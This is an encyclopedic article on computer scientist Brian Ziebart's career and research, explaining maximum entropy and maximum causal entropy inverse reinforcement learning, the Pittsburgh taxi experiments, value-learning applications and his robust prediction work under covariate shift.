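# Brian D. Ziebart: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Illinois Chicago

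## Training, posts, collaborators and awards

Brian D. Ziebart is a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) who works on machine learning. He is best known for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their behavior, which he published with three co-authors in 2008. They developed it using the routes of taxi drivers, but Ziebart's name recurs in work on getting machines to pursue human goals because most people can demonstrate a task far more easily than they can write down everything they care about while doing it. He has since worked on prediction when the training data are a poor guide, for which the Future of Life Institute gave him an AI safety grant in 2015, and on systems that learn by imitating people and outperform them.

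### Learning goals from a taxi route

If a taxi driver's car records every trip, each recorded route is a demonstration, which is an example of a person doing the task. A route has features, which are measurable properties such as travel time or the number of left turns. A reward function scores routes by how desirable they are, often by weighting each feature and adding up the results. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the driver prefers the route with the lowest score.

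Imitation learning means training a system to act from demonstrations. The direct method, behavioural cloning, copies what drivers did: if they turned right at a junction, the system turns right there too. This offers little help at a junction that no driver in the data reached. Inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control, instead infers the drivers' preferences as a reward function that explains the recorded routes. A planner can then use that function to choose or predict new routes.

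A made-up example shows how a choice reveals a preference. Suppose a driver can take ten minutes with four left turns or twelve minutes with one, and takes the second route. Score each route as its minutes plus w times its left turns, where a lower score is better. If the driver chose the route with the lower score, then 12 + w is less than 10 + 4w, so w is greater than two thirds. This driver would rather spend forty more seconds driving than make another left turn, and the same preference applies on streets where the driver has never been. Inferring preferences this way is difficult because every weight above two thirds explains the choice equally well, and real drivers do not always take the route they would prefer.

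*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) treats modelling behaviour as recovering a utility function, or reward function, that explains what people demonstrated and takes account of the context. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) learned a cost function from features of the surroundings so that a robot could plan around people on foot. Because the costs are tied to features rather than particular places, the model still works when the surroundings change or in a different environment.

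### Illinois and Carnegie Mellon

Ziebart graduated with highest honors in computer engineering from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to Samdani's (2013) notice for a talk Ziebart later gave there, *AIIS talk by Prof. Brian Ziebart on Friday, Feb 15*. On his Carnegie Mellon University homepage, Ziebart names Roy Campbell and Dan Roth as his undergraduate research supervisors. He published his first papers in 2003 with Campbell and Manuel Román, on software for "active spaces", surroundings full of networked devices.

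The paper from this period that points towards the later work is *Learning Automation Policies for Pervasive Computing Environments* (2005), by Ziebart, Roth, Campbell and Anind Dey. Its problem was how to tell a room what to do. People easily recognise the situation in which they want the lights dimmed, but they cannot define it as a function of the sensor readings that the room's computers receive, even where such a function exists. So the team let users demonstrate. In a prototype room running Gaia, the group's own system, users showed how sound and lighting should change with the application in use, the people present and where those people were. A learning program then took over the controls. In the terms of the taxi example this was copying: the program learned which settings went with which situation, with no reward function in between. (dblp's *Brian D. Ziebart*, his entry in a computer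 science bibliography, has a different title for the paper, with the same authors and conference.)

Dey became one of his two doctoral advisers at Carnegie Mellon, and J. Andrew Bagnell was the other. Bagnell's Robotics Institute profile, *J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell*, describes an interest in systems that observe their own operation and improve, and in the border between planning, control and learning. He applied this mostly to mobile robots. He also wanted probabilistic models rich enough both to make decisions and to learn them, an interest that closely matches the subject of Ziebart's thesis.

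Dey's influence shows in the everyday settings of his papers with Ziebart. A 2011 paper with Scott Davidoff and John Zimmerman used the GPS in mobile phones to learn how two-income families transport their children. The models detected pick-ups and drop-offs, predicted which parent would do the next one, and inferred whether a child was going to be left at an activity. This was useful because families seldom write their routines down, so a calendar or reminder program lacks the information to help when a day departs from the routine. Ziebart continued to publish with both Dey and Bagnell after his degree. dblp lists joint papers with Dey from 2005 to 2015 and with Bagnell from 2007 to 2021.

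Ziebart received his PhD from the Machine Learning Department in December 2010. His thesis was on maximum causal entropy, which extends the 2008 method to decisions that people make step by step. Ziebart and his UIC faculty page both give the field of his doctorate as machine learning, but UIC Today's *Computer scientist honored with NSF CAREER award* lists it as knowledge discovery and data mining, and also lists a master's degree in machine learning.

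He stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute and, according to UIC Today, the Robotics Institute. He continued working with Dey on how a single person controls something, and began working with Geoff Gordon and Katia Sycara on settings with several agents, where what one does depends on what the others may do. In 2012, Ziebart, Gordon and Sycara published a paper with Miroslav Dudík, Wendi Adair and Jeanne Brett on negotiation software that identifies and uses cultural differences. He also helped organise a workshop on new developments in imitation learning at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings.

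The driving research also had a commercial side. Ziebart co-founded NavPrescience, a Carnegie Mellon spin-off that aimed to bring personalisation and prediction to GPS devices. *Fast Planning for Dynamic Preferences*, a 2008 paper with Dey and Bagnell, suggests that such a product would need to plan quickly, because drivers trade off types of road differently and a driver's preferences may not be available until the device has to plan a route. The paper's algorithm narrows the search by reusing the best routes already found for similar preferences, and it found the optimal plan up to 60 times more efficiently than earlier methods.

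On the same homepage, Ziebart reports that he came first of 210 in a prediction market about Carnegie Mellon's Gates-Hillman building, by "buying low and selling high", and won $2,500 in a hedge fund's programming contest. He adds that the market meltdown got in the way of a lucrative career in finance.

### The group in Chicago

Ziebart joined the UIC computer science faculty as an assistant professor in 2012. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Promotion and Tenure* list for the 2018–19 academic year includes him among the new associate professors with tenure. The board approved his promotion to full professor in July 2024.

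Ziebart's group was called the Purposeful Prediction Lab, a name that fits its approach of predicting what people will do by assuming they have a goal. Mathew Monfort joined in August 2012 and completed his PhD under Ziebart in 2016, with a dissertation on inverse optimal control in large problems. To fit a reward function, a learning program must repeatedly work out what a person with that reward would do, which is slow when there are many possible situations. In 2015, Monfort, Ziebart, Brenden Lake, Patrick Lucey and Joshua Tenenbaum published one response to this problem, a method called Softstar that uses heuristics to guide the calculation.

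According to his résumé, Monfort also spent part of his doctorate in industry, working on imitation learning in Minecraft at Microsoft and on a network for autonomous driving at Nvidia. He then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first as a postdoctoral associate and from 2017 as a research scientist, and turned to video understanding. Anqi Liu, Rizal Fathony, Sima Behpour, Ashkan Rezaei and Omid Memarrast have also been first authors on several papers with Ziebart, mostly on robust prediction and fairness.

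The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of this work. Ziebart's UIC faculty page lists five NSF grants.

| Grant | Subject | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful Prediction | Forecasting human intent and action so that robots can work with people | Drew Bagnell, Martial Hebert, Anind Dey, Dieter Fox, Josh Tenenbaum |
| Robust Optimization of Loss Functions | Predictors trained for the performance measure that matters in each application | Lev Reyzin |
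| Computational tools for remotely sensed data | Extracting the behaviour of individuals, pairs and networks | Tanya Berger-Wolf, Meg Crofoot |
| The Virtual Assistant Health Coach | Summarising and assessing conversations in which people set health goals | Barbara Di Eugenio, Ben Gerber, Bing Liu, Lisa Sharp |
| Adversarial Machine Learning for Structured Prediction (CAREER) | Predicting many related variables together | None |

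The first of these was a sub-contract through which Ziebart kept working with both of his former advisers. Monfort worked on it from January 2013 to August 2016, nearly all of his time as a doctoral student.

The CAREER award, worth $500,000, is the foundation's top award for young researchers. UIC Today's article on it is undated but calls Ziebart an assistant professor, so it predates his 2018 promotion. The award supports his work on structured prediction, which covers tasks whose answers depend on one another. An autonomous car deciding whether to change lanes must jointly estimate the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the condition of the road. Ziebart's other example was deciding which pixels in an image belong to a car. Looking at each pixel alone wastes information, because car pixels tend to lie near road pixels. A system must generalise from limited experience, and Ziebart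 told the university's reporter that one way to handle this is to "make worst-case assumptions about what you don't know". His group formulated this as a game and solved it by convex optimisation, which made it efficient enough for real-time use.

Alongside his theoretical work, Ziebart spent years on two applied projects. The longer-running one concerns health coaching by text message. Its papers run from 2018, beginning with *Towards Building a Virtual Assistant Health Coach*, by Itika Gupta, Di Eugenio, Ziebart and colleagues, to 2024. To build such an assistant, the team needed to know how human coaches work, and in 2020 it published an annotated collection of text messages between coaches and their clients. Much of the later work concerns goals. A coach and a client may settle on a goal, such as a daily step count, over several messages, changing it as they go, and a useful program has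 to identify what they finally agreed. By 2021 the team was writing about summaries to support a human coach, a more modest aim than the virtual coach of 2018. Yue Zhou led the 2022 and 2024 papers, which deal with the scarcity of coaching messages compared with the text usually used to train a language system.

The other project is about robots that follow or learn from people. In teleoperation, a robot copies a person's movements, but the sensors that track the person are noisy. Christopher Schultz, Sanket Gaurav, Monfort, Lingfei Zhang and Ziebart addressed this in 2017 with *Goal-Predictive Robotic Teleoperation from Noisy Sensors*. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the robot infers the person's goal from their behavior, so it depends less on the exact measurement of each movement. A robot's arm also has different proportions and joints from a human's, so the system has to match human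 poses to robot poses. Gaurav, Zainab Al-Qurashi, Ziebart and others used deep learning for that in 2019, with virtual reality as the operator's interface. In 2023 Gaurav, Ziebart and six co-authors published *Robot Learning to Mop Like Humans Using Video Demonstrations*, in which the demonstrations are videos of a person mopping. These are much easier to collect than teleoperated demonstrations.

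In smaller collaborations well outside robotics, Ziebart has co-written papers on predicting when a house is occupied so that its thermostat can adjust in advance (2013), filtering unwanted content from web pages (2014), and judging the quality of a weld from the sound it makes (2022). As of March 2025, dblp listed 69 conference papers and five journal articles under his name, the latest on health coaching.

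### Honours

All the honours for Ziebart's papers date from 2010 to 2012. The first was for *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, which was runner-up for best student paper at ICML 2010. The paper presented the central idea of Ziebart's thesis, which received an honourable mention for the distinguished dissertation award of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science in 2011.

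That year ICML gave its best paper award to *Computational Rationalization*, by Kevin Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell. Inverse optimal control assumes a lone decision-maker who acts almost optimally, but in a game each player has to guess how the others will act. The paper replaces that assumption with one about regret, which is how much better a player could have done by choosing differently. It then picks the most uncertain prediction that fits the new assumption. The technique can predict how imperfect players will behave and infer their goals from a small number of observations. This matters for the larger aim of learning what people want, since much of what people do is a response to other people.

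In 2012, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell received a best paper nomination at the International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces for work on predicting which button or other target a user is moving the cursor towards. Software can make a target easier to hit if it can identify it in advance, but simple guesses fail when many targets sit close together. The researchers treated past cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem, much as the driver model treats a route, and learned from them to predict the intended target more accurately.

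Also in 2012, one of Ziebart's papers was runner-up for best paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision. UIC lists the honour but not the paper's title. It is almost certainly *Activity Forecasting*, by Kris Kitani, Ziebart, Bagnell and Hebert, because dblp lists no other paper of his at that conference.

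## The 2008 driver model and the 2010 thesis on maximum causal entropy

In the left-turn example, many weights explained the driver's choice. Setting every weight to zero would explain any driver's choice, because all routes would score the same and so all would be optimal. Real drivers are also inconsistent. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 college students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and only six students chose the same route every time. When behavior varies this much, there may be no useful set of weights that makes every recorded route the best one.

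Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems together. They started from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 proposal that the model's routes should have the same average features as the driver's. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should produce the same totals, on average, for the same trips. This condition works without knowledge of the driver's weights because, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, two sets of routes with equal feature totals earn equal reward whatever the weights are.

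But very different behavior can produce the same totals. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then drive in circles for 136 miles and cross 12 bridges on that one. So the team added the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the averages, their method chooses the most uncertain, which has no preferences beyond those the averages require. That distribution always has the form

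P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes and makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose two routes have rewards of −1 and −2. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to 0.503, so the model predicts that the driver takes the first route about 73% of the time and the second about 27%. The model therefore allows for a driver who sometimes takes the worse route.

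To learn the weights, a program starts with a guess and compares the features it predicts with those in the data. If drivers average two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, the program raises the penalty on left turns. If the model predicts one, the program lowers it. It repeats these adjustments until the averages match. The gap between observed and predicted features equals the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction to move the weights to make the recorded routes more probable. When each action has only one possible outcome, the problem is convex, so the program cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

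The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical. Instead, the program works backward from the destination, adding up the weights of all the routes from each junction to the destination. It then works forward from the start to calculate how often drivers would take each road under the model.

Earlier probabilistic methods had applied a similar exponential rule to each turn separately. The 2008 paper illustrates the problem with this approach using an example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same choice. A turn-by-turn model gives the third route 50% and the other two 25% each, and its probabilities change for the return trip. Ziebart's model compares whole routes, so each gets a third.

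### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The team gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Over 12 weeks the loggers recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers fitted these traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. Splitting them this way was error-prone for taxis, since letting out a passenger can look like waiting at a red light. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular.

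For the first paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. They described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. Each method had to predict a trip's route given its start and destination. One competing method, maximum margin planning, is designed to find weights that make the recorded routes better than any alternative by a clear margin.

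| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Turn-by-turn model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant, but the next-best method was only about one percentage point behind on the first measure and two on the second. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning preferences at all, which the turn-by-turn model also did. Maximum entropy had a clearer advantage in the probabilities it assigned to the routes drivers took, with an average log probability of −6.85 against −7.91 (closer to zero is better).

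The second paper used the same drivers but trained its model on 80% of the routes, and added the time of day, the day of the week and live reports of accidents, congestion and closures. It also gave each road segment its own cost. The model's routes now matched 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips almost completely, compared with 72.5% and 44.0% for the fastest route. When the destination was known, the model correctly predicted the next turn in 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at junctions. The best Markov model, which counts what drivers did before in similar circumstances, was correct 86.2% of the time. Without the information about time and traffic, the new model still reached 91.0%, so its advantage did not depend on better data.

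Adding more detail about the destination or the road already travelled to the Markov models often made their predictions worse, because few earlier trips matched the description. A cost per mile of highway, by contrast, is estimated from every trip that used a highway.

Destinations were harder to predict. After 10% of a trip, the model's prediction was 6.7 kilometers off, compared with 7.7 for the best version of Predestination, a system by Krumm and Horvitz that assumes drivers head efficiently toward their goal. Predestination was slightly better after 60% of the trip and slightly worse after 90%. Taxi drivers are an unusual test because they go almost anywhere. The researchers expected ordinary drivers to have more predictable destinations and less predictable routes.

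### Why chance outcomes needed a new principle

On a road map, turning left reliably puts the car on the road to the left. Many other actions have uncertain results, which the 2008 paper handled with an approximation. For each trajectory, or sequence of actions and outcomes, it multiplied exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along it. The authors stated that this assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behavior.

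Randomness has a large effect when, for example, a person chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays +2 or −2 at even odds. The safe trajectory has weight exp(0) = 1. The winning gamble has weight ½ × exp(2) = 3.69 and the losing one ½ × exp(−2) = 0.07. The model therefore gives the gamble a probability of 3.76/4.76, or about 79%, although both choices have an expected reward of 0. It also implies that about 98% of gambles win, although the true figure is 50%.

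This matters for inferring goals as well as for prediction. The model would fit someone who is indifferent and gambles half the time only if it included a penalty of about 1.3 for gambling. That penalty would wrongly indicate that the person dislikes risk.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) traces the error to the treatment of future events. The older model treats people as if they could choose the outcome of a chance event, with a penalty given by the logarithm of that outcome's probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half. If later rewards count for little enough, the older model predicts that people will prefer the shortcut to a slightly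 longer but completely safe path.

The remedy is to measure uncertainty differently. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the person knew when choosing it:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Sₜ is the state at step t, Aₜ is the action, and H is entropy, the average negative log probability. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on all the states, including future ones that still depend on chance. Causal entropy came from information theory, where researchers had used it to study communication channels with feedback. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), it removes the "bonus entropy" that a random environment supplies, so the model does not favor actions merely because their results are unpredictable.

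Maximizing causal entropy while matching the average features gives three equations, which a program solves backward from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q, the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward r plus the average value of the states s′ that may follow. V is the value of the state, and its sum runs over the available actions. These equations soften the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning under uncertainty, which uses the largest Q instead of the log of the sum. The softened form makes the best action the most likely, but never certain.

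In the gamble, Q is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0, the same as for the safe action, so each has a probability of 50%. The equations average over the coin toss before taking exponentials, so a lucky result cannot dominate. For the two routes with rewards of −1 and −2, V is −0.69 and the first route's probability is exp(−0.31), or 73% as before. The 2008 and 2010 models agree when each action has only one possible outcome, so the taxi results did not need revision. Ziebart and colleagues had tried an exact recursion for chance outcomes in their 2009 review, but it averaged the future values of Z, whereas the 2010 theorem averages their logarithms.

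### The worst-case guarantee and its tests

The 2010 paper also proves a guarantee about log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. A predictor that gave 73% to the chosen action loses 0.31, and one that gave 27% loses 1.31. When the world's probabilities are known, the maximum causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case expected loss among predictors that use only what has been revealed so far. The worst case is taken over all behaviors whose average features match the demonstrations.

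The model's expected loss is V at the starting state minus the expected total reward. Every behavior open to the opponent has the same average features and therefore the same expected reward, so the opponent cannot increase the loss by switching behaviors. No other predictor can guarantee a lower loss, because the opponent could behave as the model predicts, and against that behavior no prediction has a lower expected loss than the model's own. Ziebart's later work in Chicago applies the same worst-case reasoning to data that change between training and use.

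This guarantee applies to predictions and depends on having the right features, good estimates of their averages and correct probabilities for chance events. It does not establish that the learned weights reflect what the person wants.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on three simulated problems. From five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter, they learned a cost function whose best controller outperformed the demonstrations, while a controller from maximum margin planning did poorly. In a pursuit game with three players on a four-by-four grid, the causal model predicted moves better than the older treatment of chance. The game produced intricate behavior, such as one evader helping the pursuer corner another to save itself. In the third problem, a mechanic diagnosing a car that would not start might be motivated by the customer's cost, the time taken or personal profit. The causal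 model outperformed a Markov model on this problem even with a tenth of the training data.

These tests show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold. For the helicopter and the mechanic, the researchers produced imperfect behavior by adding random noise to good decisions, which is close to how the model accounts for mistakes.

Human data play a larger part in the thesis. Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, used the taxi routes and weeks of recordings of people walking indoors, and also predicted play in multi-player games that involve chance. A robot can use the pedestrian predictions to balance reaching its goal quickly against staying out of people's way. For games, the method can replace feature matching with a requirement that the players be rational in the game-theoretic sense, while otherwise keeping its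 predictions as uncertain as possible.

The journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), is more abstract. It presents the principle as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Two applications are inverse optimal control and computing equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

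### Later use in value learning

In 2022 Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. It has since entered textbooks, though *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) wrongly introduces the 2008 method as finding a distribution over reward functions, when it finds one set of weights and a distribution over behavior. Among recent applications, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats fraudsters as the experts whose rewards it recovers, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal principle to games with very large numbers of players.

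Z is harder to compute for language models. The backward calculation can sum over every route through Pittsburgh, but there is no comparable way to sum over every text a model might write. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns from expert examples to score the steps in a language model's reasoning, instead estimates Z from samples of reasoning. It draws these samples from a second model, which it trains alongside the reward function. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to understand their alignment, and describes maximum entropy as one of the standard approaches.

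Researchers have also used the model in value learning, the attempt to have machines infer what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used it to infer preferences without observing anyone's actions. If a robot enters a lived-in room and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor, someone has probably been avoiding it. Their algorithm assumes that a person has been acting according to the causal model. It accounts for the ways that person could have brought the room to its present state and searches for the reward function that makes that state most likely.

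This worked well in small simulated worlds. The robot went around the vase when told only to reach a door. When it had no task and saw apples in a basket, it continued harvesting apples. It also put a battery into a toy train to keep it running. Two general methods for penalizing side effects did so only when the stated task included keeping the train running.

The robot broke a vase that was far from any sensible route Alice could have taken, because finding the vase intact there was no evidence that she cared about it. When Shah and colleagues left Alice's starting point uncertain, the algorithm considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. The experiments also relied on hand-written features and full knowledge of how the world works, which the researchers acknowledged was unrealistic.

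The main objection to using the model this way is that people also make systematic errors, whereas Ziebart's equations treat departures from the best action as random, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed and always goes around it. The model will infer that the driver dislikes the bridge, and further trips will strengthen that inference. It may predict the driver's routes very well, but a navigation system acting on the inferred preference would keep avoiding a bridge the driver would happily use.

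A program also cannot simply learn the errors and the goals together from behavior, because someone who wants one thing and always succeeds acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always fails. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites formal results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that inferring both at once is generally impossible, and by Skalse and Abate, who showed in 2022 that assuming an incorrect model of behavior almost always gives incorrect rewards.

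One reply is to use outside information about how people err. *Supervised Reward Inference* learns the link between behavior and reward from data, so it can allow for many kinds of mistake. But supervised learning needs examples where the reward is already known, and these would be hard to get for much of what people care about.

Another reply keeps the exponential rule but adjusts how much to trust each choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's outputs and a program infers a reward function from their choices. The usual model of those choices multiplies rewards by a rationality parameter, β, before taking the exponential. If two options differ by one unit of reward, the model predicts that a person will pick the better one 73% of the time when β is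 1, 62% when it is 0.5, and 50% when it is 0. The paper proposes lowering β where a cognitive bias is likely, so that those comparisons count for less. This should limit the damage from biases that researchers can anticipate, but it cannot recover what an unbiased person would have chosen.

The random-error assumption is also useful because mistakes carry information about preferences. A person who always chose perfectly would reveal which option is best but little about how the others rank. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do, and finds that knowing they will eventually do well is not generally enough to recover all their preferences. If their choices follow the exponential rule, the paper can bound the error in the inferred rewards in terms of how often the learner visited each situation. The paper acknowledges that the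 rule is still a poor account of human limitations, since anyone who followed it exactly would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

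## Robust prediction in Chicago and the 2015 AI safety grant

On July 1, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, announced the winners of its first grants for AI safety research. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The institute recommended $134,247 for Ziebart's project, "Towards Safer Inductive Learning", according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). That amount is close to the median of the 32 project grants listed in the report.

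The call for proposals, which the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces, ruled out research that would only make AI more capable. It welcomed work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps toward solving long-term ones. Three of the winning projects were about learning people's preferences from their behavior, the subject Ziebart was already known for. His own proposal was instead about what a system should do in situations its experience doesn't cover.

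The proposal starts from the observation that "I don't know" is often a safe and appropriate answer. People become less certain as a question gets further from what they know, but standard statistical models tend to become more certain because they assume new situations will resemble old ones. Ziebart proposed a new method instead of a patch to existing ones. It would find the worst possible data that still match everything observed so far, then make the prediction that does best against those data. He also wanted to treat some mistakes as more serious than others, and to use the approach in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label.

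### When the inputs change

Machine learning usually assumes that the examples a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Covariate shift is a weaker assumption. The inputs x may occur with different frequencies, but the relation of input to answer y stays the same:

P_train(x, y) = P_train(x) P(y | x)

P_use(x, y) = P_use(x) P(y | x)

When Ziebart won the grant, he and his doctoral student Anqi Liu had already published a method for this problem. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) gives as examples a survey that some kinds of people answer more often than others and medical results from an unrepresentative part of the population.

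The usual correction is to reweight the training examples by P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that they resemble the inputs expected in use. In a made-up example, a car's designers have 99 daytime photographs and one taken at night, but the car will do half its driving at night. The night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each daytime photograph gets about 0.505. The night photograph then counts as much as the other 99 together, so if its label is wrong, the car learns the wrong thing about driving at night.

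This correction gives the right answer with unlimited data, but when data is limited and the shift is large, the result can depend on a few examples. A different sample would then have produced a different, equally confident predictor. Researchers have proved error bounds only under conditions on the size of the weights, and those conditions fail in some simple cases, such as when unusual inputs are more common in use than in training.

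### A game against the worst case

Liu and Ziebart replaced the correction with a game. The predictor assigns a probability P̂(y | x) to each possible answer. An opponent then chooses the true probabilities P̌(y | x) so as to make the predictor's log loss as large as possible on the inputs expected in use:

min over P̂, max over P̌, of the average of −log P̂(y | x)

The opponent has one restriction. On the training inputs, its answers must have the same average features as the real answers. As with the log-loss guarantee in Ziebart's thesis, the best prediction turns out to be the most uncertain one that meets this requirement. The difference is that the method measures uncertainty on the inputs expected in use, while the requirement applies to the training inputs. The solution has the form

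P̂(y | x) ∝ exp( r(x) × θ·f(x, y) ), where r(x) = P_train(x)/P_use(x)

Here f(x, y) stands for the features, θ for their learned weights, and θ·f(x, y) for the score for answer y based on the evidence. The density ratio r(x) scales that score up or down.

If there are two possible answers and the evidence favors one of them by a score of 2, then at a ratio of 1 the predictor gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the input is ten times as common in use as in training, the ratio is 0.1, the score shrinks to 0.2 and the probability falls to 55%. If nothing like the input ever occurs in training, the ratio is 0 and the probability is 50%, which represents complete uncertainty. The predictor's confidence keeps rising with the ratio, so if the input is twice as common in training as in use, the probability is 98%.

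Reweighting uses the inverse of the same ratio to give unfamiliar examples more influence on what the model learns, whereas Liu and Ziebart's method makes less confident predictions for unfamiliar inputs. They also proved that reweighting is the special case of their game in which the reweighted training averages are assumed to hold for the inputs in use. An expert who has reason to believe this can add the assumption, in full or in part, and get more confident predictions.

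The program learns θ without labeled examples from the new setting. As in the driver model, it adjusts the weights until the average features of its predictions match those of the real answers, comparing the two only on the training inputs.

In this method, each feature further restricts the opponent, whereas in logistic regression, a standard way of predicting probabilities from a weighted score, features determine how the model extrapolates. If there are too few features, the opponent can satisfy the requirement on inputs that hardly matter in use and leave the predictor guessing about the rest.

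Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four public datasets, predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous, whether a car is acceptable to a buyer, whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe, and whether a nursery application gets a recommendation. For each dataset, they drew 50 biased training samples and tested the predictors on unbiased ones. The paper plots the averages, but they gave numbers for this kind of test in their reply to the conference's reviewers, published with the reviews in NeurIPS's *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. The loss uses base-2 logarithms, so answering 50% every time gives a loss of exactly 1, and lower is better.

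| Dataset | Robust method | Logistic regression | Reweighted logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Mushroom | 0.95 | 3.90 | 2.98 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On the first three datasets, both standard methods did worse than assigning a 50% probability every time. A loss of 3.90 means that logistic regression typically gave the right answer about mushrooms a probability of 7%. The robust method's loss of 0.95 corresponds to 52%, so it avoided confident mistakes mainly by keeping its predictions close to 50%. Researchers could also get logistic regression's loss down to 1 by penalizing large weights heavily enough, but choosing the right penalty normally takes labeled examples from the new setting, which the problem assumes are unavailable.

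One reviewer pointed out that most of the results were only marginally better than a uniform guess, and wondered whether the shifts were too severe for a useful test. Liu and Ziebart replied that beating "I don't know" was hard on these tasks, and that real systems need predictors that give this answer when it is appropriate. This seems right for a system that can pass the question to someone else, but "I don't know" is less helpful to a person who has to judge a mushroom alone. On Nursery, where the patterns in the biased samples did carry over, caution made the robust method's predictions worse. It typically gave the right answer a probability of 66%, compared with 76% for the standard methods.

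### Too much caution, and the density ratio

In *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), Liu and Ziebart conceded that the earlier method can be too conservative, particularly when inputs have many features. For example, if an input has 20 independent features, each slightly less common in training than in use, with a ratio of 0.8, the ratio for the whole input is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 0.012. A score gap of 2 then gives a confidence of 50.6%, although no single feature is unusual.

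Liu and Ziebart addressed this by letting the designer specify how far each part of the evidence carries over. They divide the features into groups, called views, and scale a trusted view by its own density ratio instead of the ratio for the whole input. If all 20 features in the example are trusted views and the weights stay the same, the gap shrinks only to 1.6 and the confidence is 83%. The possible assumptions range from those of the 2014 method, which are the most cautious, to those of reweighting, which are the boldest. In a small simulation with some wrong labels, predictions improved as Liu and Ziebart assumed that the training data carried over more widely, then got worse when they assumed it carried over completely.

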